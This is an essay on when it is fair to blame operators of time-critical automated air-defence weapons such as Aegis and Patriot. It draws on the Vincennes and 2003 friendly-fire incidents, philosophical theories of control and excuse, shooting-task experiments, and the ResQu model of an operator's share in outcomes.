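# When It Is Fair to Blame the Operators of Time-Critical Automated Weapons

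## The decision a weapon crew faces and the conditions for blaming it

Time-critical automated weapons use machines for most of the work of finding, tracking and identifying targets, because the attacks they defend against leave people too little time to do it by hand. Air-defence systems are the standard example. The US Navy's Aegis system protects ships against aircraft and anti-ship missiles, and the US Army's Patriot batteries protect sites on land against aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper on military trust in automation, traces the origins of both to the late 1960s.

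These weapons sometimes kill the wrong people. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed coalition personnel. After such an event, attention goes first to the crew, and especially to the operator, meaning a crew member who can approve, stop or override an engagement. (On a US warship the commanding officer normally decides whether to fire, so the commander is the obvious person to blame there.) Whether the blame is fair depends on what that person could control, what they could know, and what else they could reasonably have done. Judging this requires knowing how an engagement runs and where a person can intervene.

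### From detection to the last moment to abort

An engagement is the whole sequence from detecting an object to firing at it or holding fire. It begins with detection, when a radar picks up an echo. The main Aegis radar searches, tracks and guides missiles all at once, and it can follow more than 100 targets. It can also be wrong. Turbulent air and cluttered coastlines, Montgomery notes, can make a radar of this kind register contacts that do not exist or miss contacts that do. (The actual error rate is classified.)

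The computer next joins successive echoes into a track, its running record of one object, and the display shows the track as a symbol. From then on the crew, who cannot see the aircraft from their windowless control room, deal mostly with the symbol.

Labelling gives the track an identity, such as friendly, unknown or hostile. Aegis does this with if-then rules that test the track's position, height, course and speed, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. The rules also test its reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that queries an aircraft and reads a coded answer. The crew writes these rules before a deployment, based on what it has learned about likely threats in the region, and should rewrite them when the ship moves to another region. So people make some of the judgments in an engagement weeks before it starts. People can also label a track by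 hand, and they can get it wrong. The Vincennes crew classed the airliner as a hostile F-14 fighter, although the ship's computer had correctly read its IFF signal as civilian.

If the label is hostile, the system calculates where an interceptor would have to go to meet the object and selects a weapon. Someone then consents to this proposal, refuses it, or does nothing, and the weapon either launches or doesn't. Launch is the last moment to abort unless the interceptor can take commands in flight, in which case an operator can still call off the engagement.

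### Who does what in approval mode and in veto mode

In approval mode, the weapon fires only if the operator consents. In veto mode, it fires unless the operator stops it within a set time, called the veto window. The machinery that leads up to the operator's decision can be identical in both modes, but an operator who freezes prevents the shot in approval mode and allows it in veto mode. Some weapons need no human input after activation, so an operator who freezes has no effect on whether they fire.

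| Step | Approval mode | Veto mode | No human input after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | System | System | System |
| Tracking | System | System | System |
| Labelling | System; crew may correct it | System; crew may correct it | System |
| Proposal | System presents a target and waits | System presents a target and the veto window starts | System selects a target; nobody need see it |
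| Human decision | Operator or commander consents or refuses | Operator or commander stops the engagement or lets the window run out | None at this point; somebody decided earlier to activate the weapon |
| Launch | Follows consent | Follows the end of the window | Follows the system's own selection |
| Last moment to abort | Operator, if the weapon still accepts a command | Operator, if the weapon still accepts a command | The design assigns it to nobody |

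Official American definitions make nearly the same distinctions. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, covers approval mode under semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track, identify and prioritise targets by itself, and may even time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to engage. Veto mode corresponds to the directive's operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further input but let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, calls approval mode "human in the loop", veto mode "human on the loop", and the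 remaining arrangement "human out of the loop".

The official scheme has a wrinkle that matters for blame. The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so on paper veto mode sits with the weapons that nobody supervises, and approval mode sits apart. Yet the department also exempts many veto-mode weapons from the special review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that the targets are materiel (roughly, equipment as opposed to people). Air defence against missiles is the plainest case. (These are the definitions of January 2023. President Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive, with early September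 2026 as the deadline, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.)

Someone other than the operator often chooses the weapon's operating mode. Aegis can run from detection to firing with people only monitoring it, but the Navy has chosen to interrupt that sequence for a human decision before firing. It does this partly through the if-then rules and partly through the Fire Inhibit Switch, a physical, keyed switch that disables the launchers. Operators whom Montgomery interviewed said this was because the decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer and because they did not trust the system enough to let it fire unsupervised.

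The Army took the opposite approach with Patriot in 2003. Crews ran it in an automatic mode and had learned in training to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attack, but in the first 30 days of the war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. After the third friendly-fire incident killed a US Navy pilot, crews were told to stop using the fully automatic modes. This changed the default way they operated the system without changing the hardware. Newer weapons can also do more on their own than their owners allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but in practice waits for an operator to approve or abort each attack.

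### Causing a harm, deserving blame and being liable

An operator who consents to a shot is one cause of what follows, along with the radar, the programmer who wrote the labelling software and the officer who chose the mode. Being a cause is not enough to show that the operator was at fault. The Department of Defense calls a strike on something that commanders or operators did not mean to target an "unintended engagement", and lists human error, faulty human-machine interaction, software errors, jamming and decoys among the failures that can lead to one. An investigation has to establish which of these happened, and even if it finds human error, it has not yet shown that anyone is to blame.

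A person is blameworthy when it is fitting to reproach them for what they did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from having a responsibility in the sense of a job or duty. It also reports that nearly all theorists of what a blameworthy person must know think blame is fitting because of what the person did, regardless of any good that might come from blaming them. A navy that punishes a captain so that other captains will be careful may have a decent reason to do so, but that reason doesn't show that the captain deserved the punishment.

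Legal liability is also distinct from blame, because courts use different tests and may apply them to a party other than the crew. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the case at the International Court of Justice concerned the United States, which argued that the ship had acted in self-defence and that the deaths were incidental to a lawful use of force. A court could reject that argument and hold a state liable without finding that anyone aboard had behaved badly. A careless operator may also deserve blame where no law provides a penalty, or where the carelessness happened to do no harm.

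People can defend a crew by offering a justification or an excuse. To justify an act is to claim that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. To excuse it is to concede that it was wrong but deny that the person is to blame, or fully to blame. If a battery destroys a real missile on its way to a city and the debris wrecks a house, the commander would offer a justification, saying that firing was the right thing to do and would be right again. It seems wrong to say the same if the battery destroys a friendly aircraft that its display showed as a missile, so the crew has to offer an excuse instead.

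"Excuse" is a better word than "justification" when a crew shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft. The aircraft threatened nobody, so nothing about it justified shooting it down, and any defence of the crew has to rest on what it could see, what it could do and how long it had. Not everybody classifies the cases this way. Montgomery writes that firing was justified as self-defence, given what the commander of the Vincennes could reasonably have known at the time. Montgomery contrasts this with the view of the legal scholar David Linnan, who called the shooting "mistaken self-defense" and held that the mistake did not excuse the use of force. Linnan, however, was writing about states' liability to one another.

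### Three conditions for fair blame

Blame for a wrongful act is fair only if three conditions all hold. People ordinarily excuse themselves by denying one of them, saying "I couldn't stop it", "I couldn't have known", or "What else was I supposed to do?"

Under the control condition, blame is fair only if the person had enough control over the conduct. An operator doesn't meet this condition if the stop command never reaches the launcher or the alert appears after the missile has gone. Philosophers disagree about what control is, but in practice it requires more than a working button: the operator's decision must be able to affect whether the weapon fires, and the operator must be in a state to make that decision.

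The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and why it mattered. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a pilot who starts a take-off without releasing the gust lock, the device that holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still. She does not know the lock is on, so she does not know she is doing anything wrong. She is still blameworthy if she is to blame for not knowing. An operator who approves fire on a track labelled hostile may be in much the same position, believing they are stopping a missile when they are killing a colleague. Theories also disagree about what knowledge blame requires. The Department of Defense makes designers partly responsible for what operators know by requiring displays that trained operators can readily understand, for instance by showing clearly which actions the operator has to perform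 and which the system will perform by itself.

A reasonable alternative is another course that the person could have taken and could fairly have been expected to take. An operator is nearly always physically able to wait for a better radar picture, but it may not be fair to expect them to wait if that means a real missile hits the crew. A check that everyone would want the operator to make is not an alternative if it takes longer than the time left. According to the encyclopedia, it is widely accepted that a person is directly to blame for an act only if it would have been reasonable to expect them to avoid it.

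A responsibility gap opens when a machine does harm and no person meets the conditions for blame, because nobody had enough control over what it did or could have foreseen it. An operator may still get the blame, as the last person in the sequence and the easiest to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern, in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over a system's behaviour. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to a summary of the work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

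### An invented case: 40 seconds

An air-defence system detects and tracks a friendly aircraft returning from a mission, but mislabels it as an incoming missile. An alert appears on the operator's display. The operator then has 40 seconds, after which no decision, including an order to abort, can change the outcome. The operator could use that time in four ways.

| Action | Time needed (invented) |
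|---|---|
| Notice and read the alert | 10 seconds |
| Send an IFF query and read the result | 10 seconds |
| Check by voice with a neighbouring unit | 25 seconds |
| Decide and act | 8 seconds |

All the numbers, including the 40 seconds, are invented, and real engagements vary a great deal. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the airliner as a possible threat and deciding to fire, more than five times as long. The mistake is plausible, since the Patriot's radar misidentified coalition aircraft as incoming enemy missiles in 2003.

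The four actions take 53 seconds when done one after another, but the operator has only 40, so the operator cannot do them all. Reading the alert, deciding and acting take 18 seconds. The remaining 22 seconds are enough for the IFF query but three seconds too short for the voice check.

The case has two versions, which differ in what happens if the operator is still unsure when the 40 seconds run out. In approval mode, the weapon does not launch without the operator's consent, so the pilot lands. (Had the label been right, the missile would have got through.) In veto mode, the weapon launches unless the operator stops it, so the pilot dies, even though the operator had the same doubts and saw the same display.

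## Control and alternatives when there are only seconds to decide

In both versions of the 40-second case the operator has a working button, but that may not amount to control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on the governance of artificial intelligence, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system's recommendations. Some philosophers judge control by how the person came to act, and others by what else the person could have done. The two approaches can lead to opposite verdicts about a crew with seconds to decide.

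### Guidance control

The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that blame requires what they call guidance control. A person has it when the act comes from the person's own mechanism and that mechanism is responsive enough to reasons. Fischer (2010) explains in *Precis of My Way* that "mechanism" means roughly the way in which the act came about, for example through ordinary practical reasoning or through a neurosurgeon's electrode.

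Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the exact requirements for being responsive enough:

- The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons, including some moral ones. There must be possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person recognises that reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern.
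- The mechanism must be at least weakly reactive to reasons. In at least one possible situation where it operates, the person must recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and do otherwise for that reason.

The requirement of a pattern rules out people who recognize reasons haphazardly. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. They would have recognized a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless something makes sense of this difference, the buyer is too erratic to count as responsible.

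Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. They require only one possible reaction because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to every such reason. Many of their critics reject this claim, and the claim matters a good deal for people who fire quickly.

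Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, recognised a reason to hold fire and acted on it in a moment. He came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An air-defence operator looks at a symbol, which can't show panic, so even a very alert operator has fewer reasons available to recognise.

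### Which mechanism to test

Fischer says to hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually produced the act and then vary the circumstances. Suppose an operator consents to a shot after 18 seconds, following a routine from training: read the label, check that the object is approaching, consent. Given five minutes, the same operator would think harder. The table compares the routine with this harder thinking in four variations on the case (the routine and the results are invented).

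| What changes | Operator deliberating | Operator following the routine |
|---|---|---|
| The label switches to friendly | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| The IFF reply is friendly but the label stays hostile | Holds fire | Consents |
| The track slows to a speed no missile could fly at | Holds fire | Consents |
| A neighbouring unit calls to say the aircraft is theirs | Holds fire | Consents |

Deliberation passes the test easily. The routine is weakly reactive, because an operator who follows it holds fire when the label switches. But that operator misses three good reasons out of four, which is hard to call regular receptivity. So the operator has guidance control if the investigator tests deliberation, but probably not if the investigator tests the routine.

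Fischer's instruction favours testing the routine, since the operator never deliberated. This seems to excuse the operator for the shot itself, so any blame would have to attach to an earlier choice, perhaps one made by whoever taught the routine. But the routine can also be described more broadly, as "a trained operator judging a track in a hurry", which covers every drill in which this operator noticed something odd and held fire. Fischer relies on intuition to say when two mechanisms are the same, and claims only that people have such intuitions about clear cases. This case isn't clear, so an investigator who has already decided on a verdict could choose the description that supports it.

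Nobody can observe what the operator would do in other possible situations, but training records may show what the operator did in drills, under the same time pressure, when the label and the IFF reply disagreed. If the operator usually held fire, the hurried routine was receptive after all. If no drill included a false label, the records can't settle the question, and it would be unfair to assume the answer that counts against the operator.

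### A reason the operator could not recognise

A person may be unable to recognise a particular reason even when their mechanism meets both requirements. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see this about your pain in any possible situation where he acts from the same mechanism. His mechanism is receptive to plenty of reasons and reactive to at least one, so he is responsible on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

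Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern of recognition is too strange to be understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain matters. It also doesn't help to claim that anyone who recognises one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type, because Tony might be unable to recognise any pain-based reasons in a situation where there are no other reasons.

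Todd and Tognazzini's preferred repair is to also require that the mechanism be receptive to the actual reason. There must be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the person recognises that reason.

Tony knows that the slap will hurt but can't see why that matters, whereas an operator usually knows that killing a colleague matters but can't see that this track is a colleague. The repair works for both, and it means that an operator's general competence doesn't show that they could have recognised this particular reason. An operator may have an excellent record of spotting decoys, clutter and dropped tracks and still have had no way of detecting the one fault that killed somebody, for instance because the display showed the label but not the raw IFF reply.

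The repair is also weak because it is satisfied if the operator recognises the reason in just one possible situation. An operator who could have glanced at the right corner of the screen by luck would count as able to recognise the reason, even if no one could fairly have expected them to.

### Whether blame needs an alternative

On the traditional view, people are to blame only if they could have done otherwise. Fischer calls this ability to do otherwise regulative control and denies that blame requires it. He imagines a driver who steers right without knowing that the steering is broken and that the car would have gone right whichever way the driver turned the wheel. The driver still guides the car to the right in the normal way, but could not have made it go left.

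A defender of the traditional view will point out that the driver could at least have tried to go left. Harry Frankfurt's examples from 1969 remove even that option. In them, someone stands ready to interfere with a person's brain at the first sign of an inclination to choose differently. The person never shows one, decides unaided and does wrong, so the intervener never acts. The person seems responsible despite having had no alternative. Fischer argues that any tiny difference that remains possible, which he calls a "flicker of freedom", is too slight to be what makes the person responsible.

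David Widerker, a philosopher who defends the traditional view, responded by asking what the person should have done instead. When we blame people, we hold that they ought to have acted differently, but a tightly built Frankfurt case leaves no alternative that we can say they should have taken. Frankfurt's supporters can reply that a device cannot change the moral character of a decision it played no part in, and the dispute remains open.

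An investigator of a shootdown can mostly do without settling this debate. Operators have no intervener in their brains and can nearly always refuse consent, so there is nearly always an answer to Widerker's question. The difficulty is deciding whether that answer is reasonable. The main constraint is time, which differs from Frankfurt's device because the operator knows about it. Fischer compares the driver to John Locke's man who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. The lock plays no part in the man's reasoning, which is why it doesn't seem to excuse him. But an operator watching a countdown skips a check because there is no time for it. Since the lack of an alternative is part of why the operator acted that way, even someone who sides with Frankfurt can accept it as an excuse.

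*Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin 2013) offers a theory that properly accounts for time pressure. Brink and Nelkin argue that blame presupposes a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. This opportunity requires both normative competence, the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, and situational control, circumstances that let the person use that capacity. They took situational control from criminal law, and they think moral philosophers, who focus on capacities, tend to neglect it. They also treat recognising reasons and acting on them as equally important, whereas Fischer and Ravizza set a much lower bar for acting on them.

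*How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility* defends a version of the fair opportunity standard under which people can be responsible without total control over what they do. A standard that required total control would excuse every operator, because no operator controls the radar, the weather or the enemy.

In *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, a review of a later book by Brink, Morse (2023) cannot see what "fair opportunity" adds to the specific criteria that fall under it. For a weapon crew, this criticism is partly right. Once an investigator knows that the operator understood the task, could act on that understanding and had 40 seconds, there is no further fact to look for. But fair opportunity still explains why the investigator should consider the time available. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects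 that Brink's theory cannot account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. This is a reason to keep a separate knowledge condition.

### The time budget

The operator has to make any check after reading the alert and before deciding. With the invented times from the 40-second case, a 20-second window leaves no time for a check.

| Course of action | Time needed | With 40 seconds | With 20 seconds |
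|---|---|---|---|
| Read, decide | 10 + 8 = 18 seconds | Fits, 22 to spare | Fits, 2 to spare |
| Read, IFF query, decide | 10 + 10 + 8 = 28 seconds | Fits, 12 to spare | 8 too long |
| Read, voice check, decide | 10 + 25 + 8 = 43 seconds | 3 too long | 23 too long |

When the operator has 40 seconds, the answer to Widerker's question is "run the IFF query". The operator has to start it by the 22-second mark, which allows at most 12 seconds of hesitation. The voice check is not an answer, because even if the operator hands the call to a second crew member after reading the alert, the reply arrives with only five seconds left.

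The query might go unanswered, for example because the aircraft's equipment was broken, and the operator would then know no more than before. But an operator who didn't send it would still have skipped a check they had time for.

With 20 seconds, the operator can only consent on the strength of the label or hold fire without being able to check it. This changes the verdict even if the operator's mind works in exactly the same way in both cases. A test of the operator's general capacities would miss the change because only the situation differs.

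The 20-second limit makes no difference to an operator who never runs IFF queries and wouldn't have run one even with an hour to spare. For this operator, the limit is like Locke's locked door. Someone who sides with Frankfurt may say that the shortage of time is therefore no excuse. That seems half right. The operator deserves criticism for a careless habit, but a careful operator could not have run the query in 20 seconds either, so it is hard to blame the habit for this death.

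### The cost of holding fire

Whether it is reasonable to hold fire without knowing what the target is depends on what happens if the missile is real. *Feasibility of a Non-Anticipatory, Random-Action Target System to Improve Shooting Performance* points out that soldiers and police can err by shooting the wrong person or by failing to shoot when they must. After a friendly aircraft has been shot down, it is easy to forget the risk of failing to stop a real missile.

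A rough calculation shows how the stakes bear on the choice. Let *p* be the chance that the object is a real missile, given everything the operator can see. Let *M* be the number of people the missile would kill if it got through, *k* the chance that the interceptor would stop it, and *A* the number of people aboard the aircraft if the label is wrong. Assume that the interceptor always destroys an aircraft it is fired at. The expected deaths are then:

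- *pM* from holding fire
- *p*(1 − *k*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*A* from firing

Holding fire costs fewer lives on average when *p* is below *A* / (*A* + *kM*).

Suppose an operator must decide whether a contact is a missile that would kill 20 people or an aircraft with a crew of two, and that the interceptor stops a missile 80% of the time. Firing saves more lives on average if the probability that the contact is a missile is above 2 / (2 + 16), or about 11%. It would be harsh to say that an operator who thought the two equally likely should have held fire. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 95%, and holding fire is the reasonable course unless the operator is nearly certain that the contact is a missile.

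Expected deaths aren't the only thing that matters. Many people think it is worse to kill someone who threatens nobody than to fail to save someone from an attack, and on that view the operator needs to be surer before firing. No one can work out how sure the operator must be in the eight seconds set aside for deciding, so somebody has to settle it in advance, usually through rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how force may be used.

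In the 40-second case, the stakes don't excuse skipping the query. A decision at 28 seconds is as effective as one at 18, so no lives are lost by querying first, even if the missile is real. In a real engagement, a later shot may have less chance of hitting. The need to protect the crew is a strong defense for firing, but a poor one for firing without querying first.

### Experiments on failing to hold back a shot

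The time budget assumes that operators will hold fire when they see a reason to. Experiments with guns suggest that people can fail to do so when they shoot quickly and often.

In a laboratory exercise called the Sustained Attention to Response Task, people press a button for nearly every number that appears and must hold back for one rare number. Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015) turned it into a simulated gunfight in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*. Students with little or no experience of firearms carried infrared guns through nine zones of a building, where research assistants waited, wearing a hat if they were foes and no hat if they were friends. Friends and foes alike pointed guns at the student. Students shot 3.6% of the friends when 11% of the people were foes, 4.8% when 50% were foes, and 23.5% when 89% were foes. They never failed to shoot a foe.

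Only seven students' results counted, and in the 89% condition each of them met about four friends, so the 23.5% comes from fewer than 30 encounters. A second experiment was sturdier. Thirteen people stood in a hallway while an assistant stepped into a doorway 5.8 metres away for about a second and a half, once every four seconds, 180 times. The direction of the assistant's cap showed whether to shoot. Participants shot 32.7% of friends when 89% of appearances were foes, and 1.2% when 11% were. Those who fired faster shot more friends. (Wilson, Head and Helton (2013), in *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, give matching figures for 13 people, apparently from the same experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

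Trained soldiers also make this error. Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, had 20 US infantrymen fire live rounds at pop-up targets that appeared for 0.6 seconds, 80% of which they were supposed to shoot. After 49 minutes of a documentary about trains, their rate of decision errors was 32%. After 49 minutes of the button-pressing task it was 48%, though their aim was no worse. (Fatigue as an excuse is a subject of its own, along with fear.)

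Why people make these errors matters for blame. Head and colleagues believe that shooters are often fully aware of the no-shoot signal but have built up a rhythm of firing that they cannot stop in time. Manly, Robertson and colleagues (1999), in *The absent mind*, had attributed errors in the button-pressing task to lapses of sustained attention. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, a shooter whose attention lapsed failed to recognise the reason not to shoot, while one who couldn't stop recognised it but failed to react to it. Wilson and colleagues regard the attention account as largely discredited, but they are a party to the dispute, and Wilson, Head and Helton worked on both the simulated and the live-fire studies.

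If the shooters saw the signal, their errors are a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is all of a piece. Participants in the hallway held fire for about two thirds of the friends. Weak reactivity requires only a single such reaction, so on this account they could also have reacted to the friends they shot. Perhaps they could in some sense, but that is a strange thing to tell someone whose finger was already moving. Fischer has said that he could give up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece if necessary. Brink and Nelkin's equal weighting seems better suited to these cases, because it lets an investigator ask directly whether the person was able to stop at that speed.

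The shooters had some control over their speed. The experimenters had told them to be both fast and accurate, and those who took longer made fewer mistakes. The shooters could have gone slower, but whether that was a reasonable alternative depends on the consequences of a slow shot, and in a real gunfight the shooter could die.

These results apply only partly to air defence. *Examining cognition in action*, a study of soldiers in augmented-reality drills, reports that laboratory tests of attentional control predict performance on combat-relevant tasks, so the button-pressing exercise probably measures something that matters in the field. But participants in the hallway fired about 1.1 seconds after their signal, while the operator in the invented case has at least 18 seconds. A runaway response might explain the final press of a button, but it hardly explains a whole engagement in which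 the operator never looked at the IFF reply. The excuse is most plausible in a saturation attack, when an operator has consented to engaging a string of real missiles and the next track is a friendly aircraft. The results give it little support on a quiet watch with one alert, because participants rarely shot friends when foes were rare.

### Whether a trained reflex is the operator's own

Crews drill so that they can act without stopping to think. An operator might therefore say that the training fired the missile. Fischer's theory has a place for this defence, since guidance control requires that the mechanism be the person's own. He thinks people make a mechanism their own by seeing themselves as agents in a certain way, and so taking responsibility for acting from that kind of mechanism. Hypnosis and secret brain stimulation fail this test. An operator who knows that drills will shape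 what they do under pressure, and who takes the post anyway, seems to pass it. The case is less clear for an operator who has no idea that months of drills with nothing but real missiles have made them quick to consent. (Fischer admits that many philosophers dislike this subjective element, and says that he could manage without it.)

Operators can't reasonably be expected to understand exactly why they acted. Doris (2018), in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, points to psychological research in which people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their own behaviour. If responsibility required accurate self-awareness, people would regularly not be responsible for what they do, in everyday life as well as in control rooms. So if an operator honestly can't explain why they pressed "consent", that doesn't show that the act wasn't their own.

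An act can also be a person's own without revealing anything bad about them. For example, an operator who cares about friendly pilots might see the friendly IFF reply, mean to refuse, and press "consent" because their hand did that in the last 40 drills. This is a performance mistake, a failure to do what the person values and can normally do. Amaya says in *Agency and Mistakes* that philosophers have focused too much on successful action, and that mistakes can teach us a lot about what kind of agents we are.

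Performance mistakes are a problem for the common view that a person is to blame only if they have a moral defect and no excuse. An operator who makes such a mistake has no moral defect, since they cared about the right things and meant to do the right thing. They don't have an obvious excuse either, because nobody forced them and they had the facts. Yet people often think it is reasonable to hold someone responsible for a slip like this, especially when lives depend on getting it right. Some philosophers therefore reject the common view and conclude that a person can be responsible without having a moral defect.

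That conclusion seems right about whose act it was, but it doesn't follow that reproach is always fair. When ordinary people shoot about a third of the friends they meet in a task, the task may be partly to blame. Whether reproach is fair depends on whether the operator had a chance to catch the slip. Someone who pulls a trigger has no such chance, because the shot can't be called back. An operator who presses the wrong button 18 seconds into the 40-second case has another 22 seconds to notice and abort.

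## Measuring the operator's share in the outcome

An operator may have controlled a shot but contributed little to it, because the machine found the target, labelled it and proposed the engagement. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a model that estimates how much of a human-machine system's output comes from the human alone. Douer and Meyer demonstrate it on a weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets automatically but leaves the final decision to an operator.

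They use "responsibility" to mean a person's actual influence on outcomes, not blame or liability, so "share" is a less misleading name for their number.

### Entropy and the formula

The model comes from information theory. Its basic quantity, entropy, measures how hard an outcome is to predict, in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has about 0.29 bits, since someone who always guesses heads will rarely be wrong. For a variable *X* whose possible values *x* have probabilities *p*(*x*), the entropy is:

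H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Conditional entropy, written H(*X* | *Y*), is the uncertainty about *X* that remains on average for someone who already knows *Y*. Douer and Meyer define the human's share as:

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*)

- *Z* is the action that the whole system ends up taking, such as firing or holding fire.
- *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements, such as a track's speed and height.
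- *Y*ₐ is the machine's analysis, the probability it assigns to each possible state of the world.
- *Y*ₛ is the action the machine selects.

The operator's share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the output, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the output is independent of them. Douer and Meyer attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the operator because they assume that the system has no random noise.

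For a weapon whose operator always has the final word, the formula reduces to H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*), where *X* is the operator's choice and *Y* is the machine's classification. This version covers both approval mode and veto mode, so an operator can have the same share in both. (It leaves out how long the operator has to decide.)

### A worked example

Suppose the system recommends firing half the time, and the operator departs from its recommendation 5% of the time after either recommendation. The uncertainty left about the operator's action once the recommendation is known is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. The departures in the two directions balance, so the operator fires half the time overall and H(*X*) is one bit. The operator's share is therefore 0.29 / 1, or 29%.

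| Operator departs from the recommendation | Uncertainty left once the recommendation is known | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 0% |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 5% of the time | 0.29 bits | 29% |
| 50% of the time | 1 bit | 100% |
| Always | 0 bits | 0% |

The formula measures how unpredictable the operator is to someone who knows what the machine recommended. The 29% is therefore not the fraction of engagements the operator decided. The operator changed only 5% of them, and the share is larger because rare departures from the recommendations are hard to predict. The last row shows an unrealistic case in which the operator always does the opposite of what the machine recommends. That operator reverses every outcome but has a share of zero, because the recommendation fully predicts the operator's choice.

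The operator's share also depends on how often the system recommends firing, which the operator doesn't control. An operator who refuses 5% of recommendations to fire and accepts every recommendation to hold has a share of about 14% if the system recommends firing on half of all tracks. The same behavior gives a share of about 4% if the system recommends firing on one track in a hundred.

### What the model predicts

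To predict the operator's share, Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and combines its classification with independent information. They describe the skill of both the operator and the machine by detection sensitivity, which is the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average reading for a non-target. A detector with a sensitivity of zero can't tell targets from non-targets.

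The more sensitive the machine is relative to the operator, the less a rational operator contributes to the outcome. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the operator's share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. They conclude that rules requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because that person may have little effect on the outcome.

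This holds when the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors the same way. If the designers worry far more than the operator about letting a missile through, the machine will call many more objects hostile than the operator would, so a rational operator will rely on it less. In one calculation with a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, a large difference of this kind raised the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

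### Experiments with an automated assistant

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. Participants played factory inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and judged whether it came from a group of mostly short rectangles (intact items) or mostly long ones (defective items). The groups overlapped, and the experimenters varied the overlap to make the participant a strong or weak detector. A red or green light showed the classification made by one of two automated systems, a weak one that was right 69% of the time or a strong one that was right 87% of the time.

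In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with both systems. In the second, 30 students, all weak detectors, worked with two strong systems, one of which gave many false alarms to avoid missing defects. The table compares an ideal participant's share, the average share computed from participants' actions, and participants' average rating of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant and system | Ideal share | Measured share | Self-rating |
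|---|---|---|---|
| Weak participant, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak participant, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong participant, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong participant, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: strong system, same priorities as the participant | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: strong system, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

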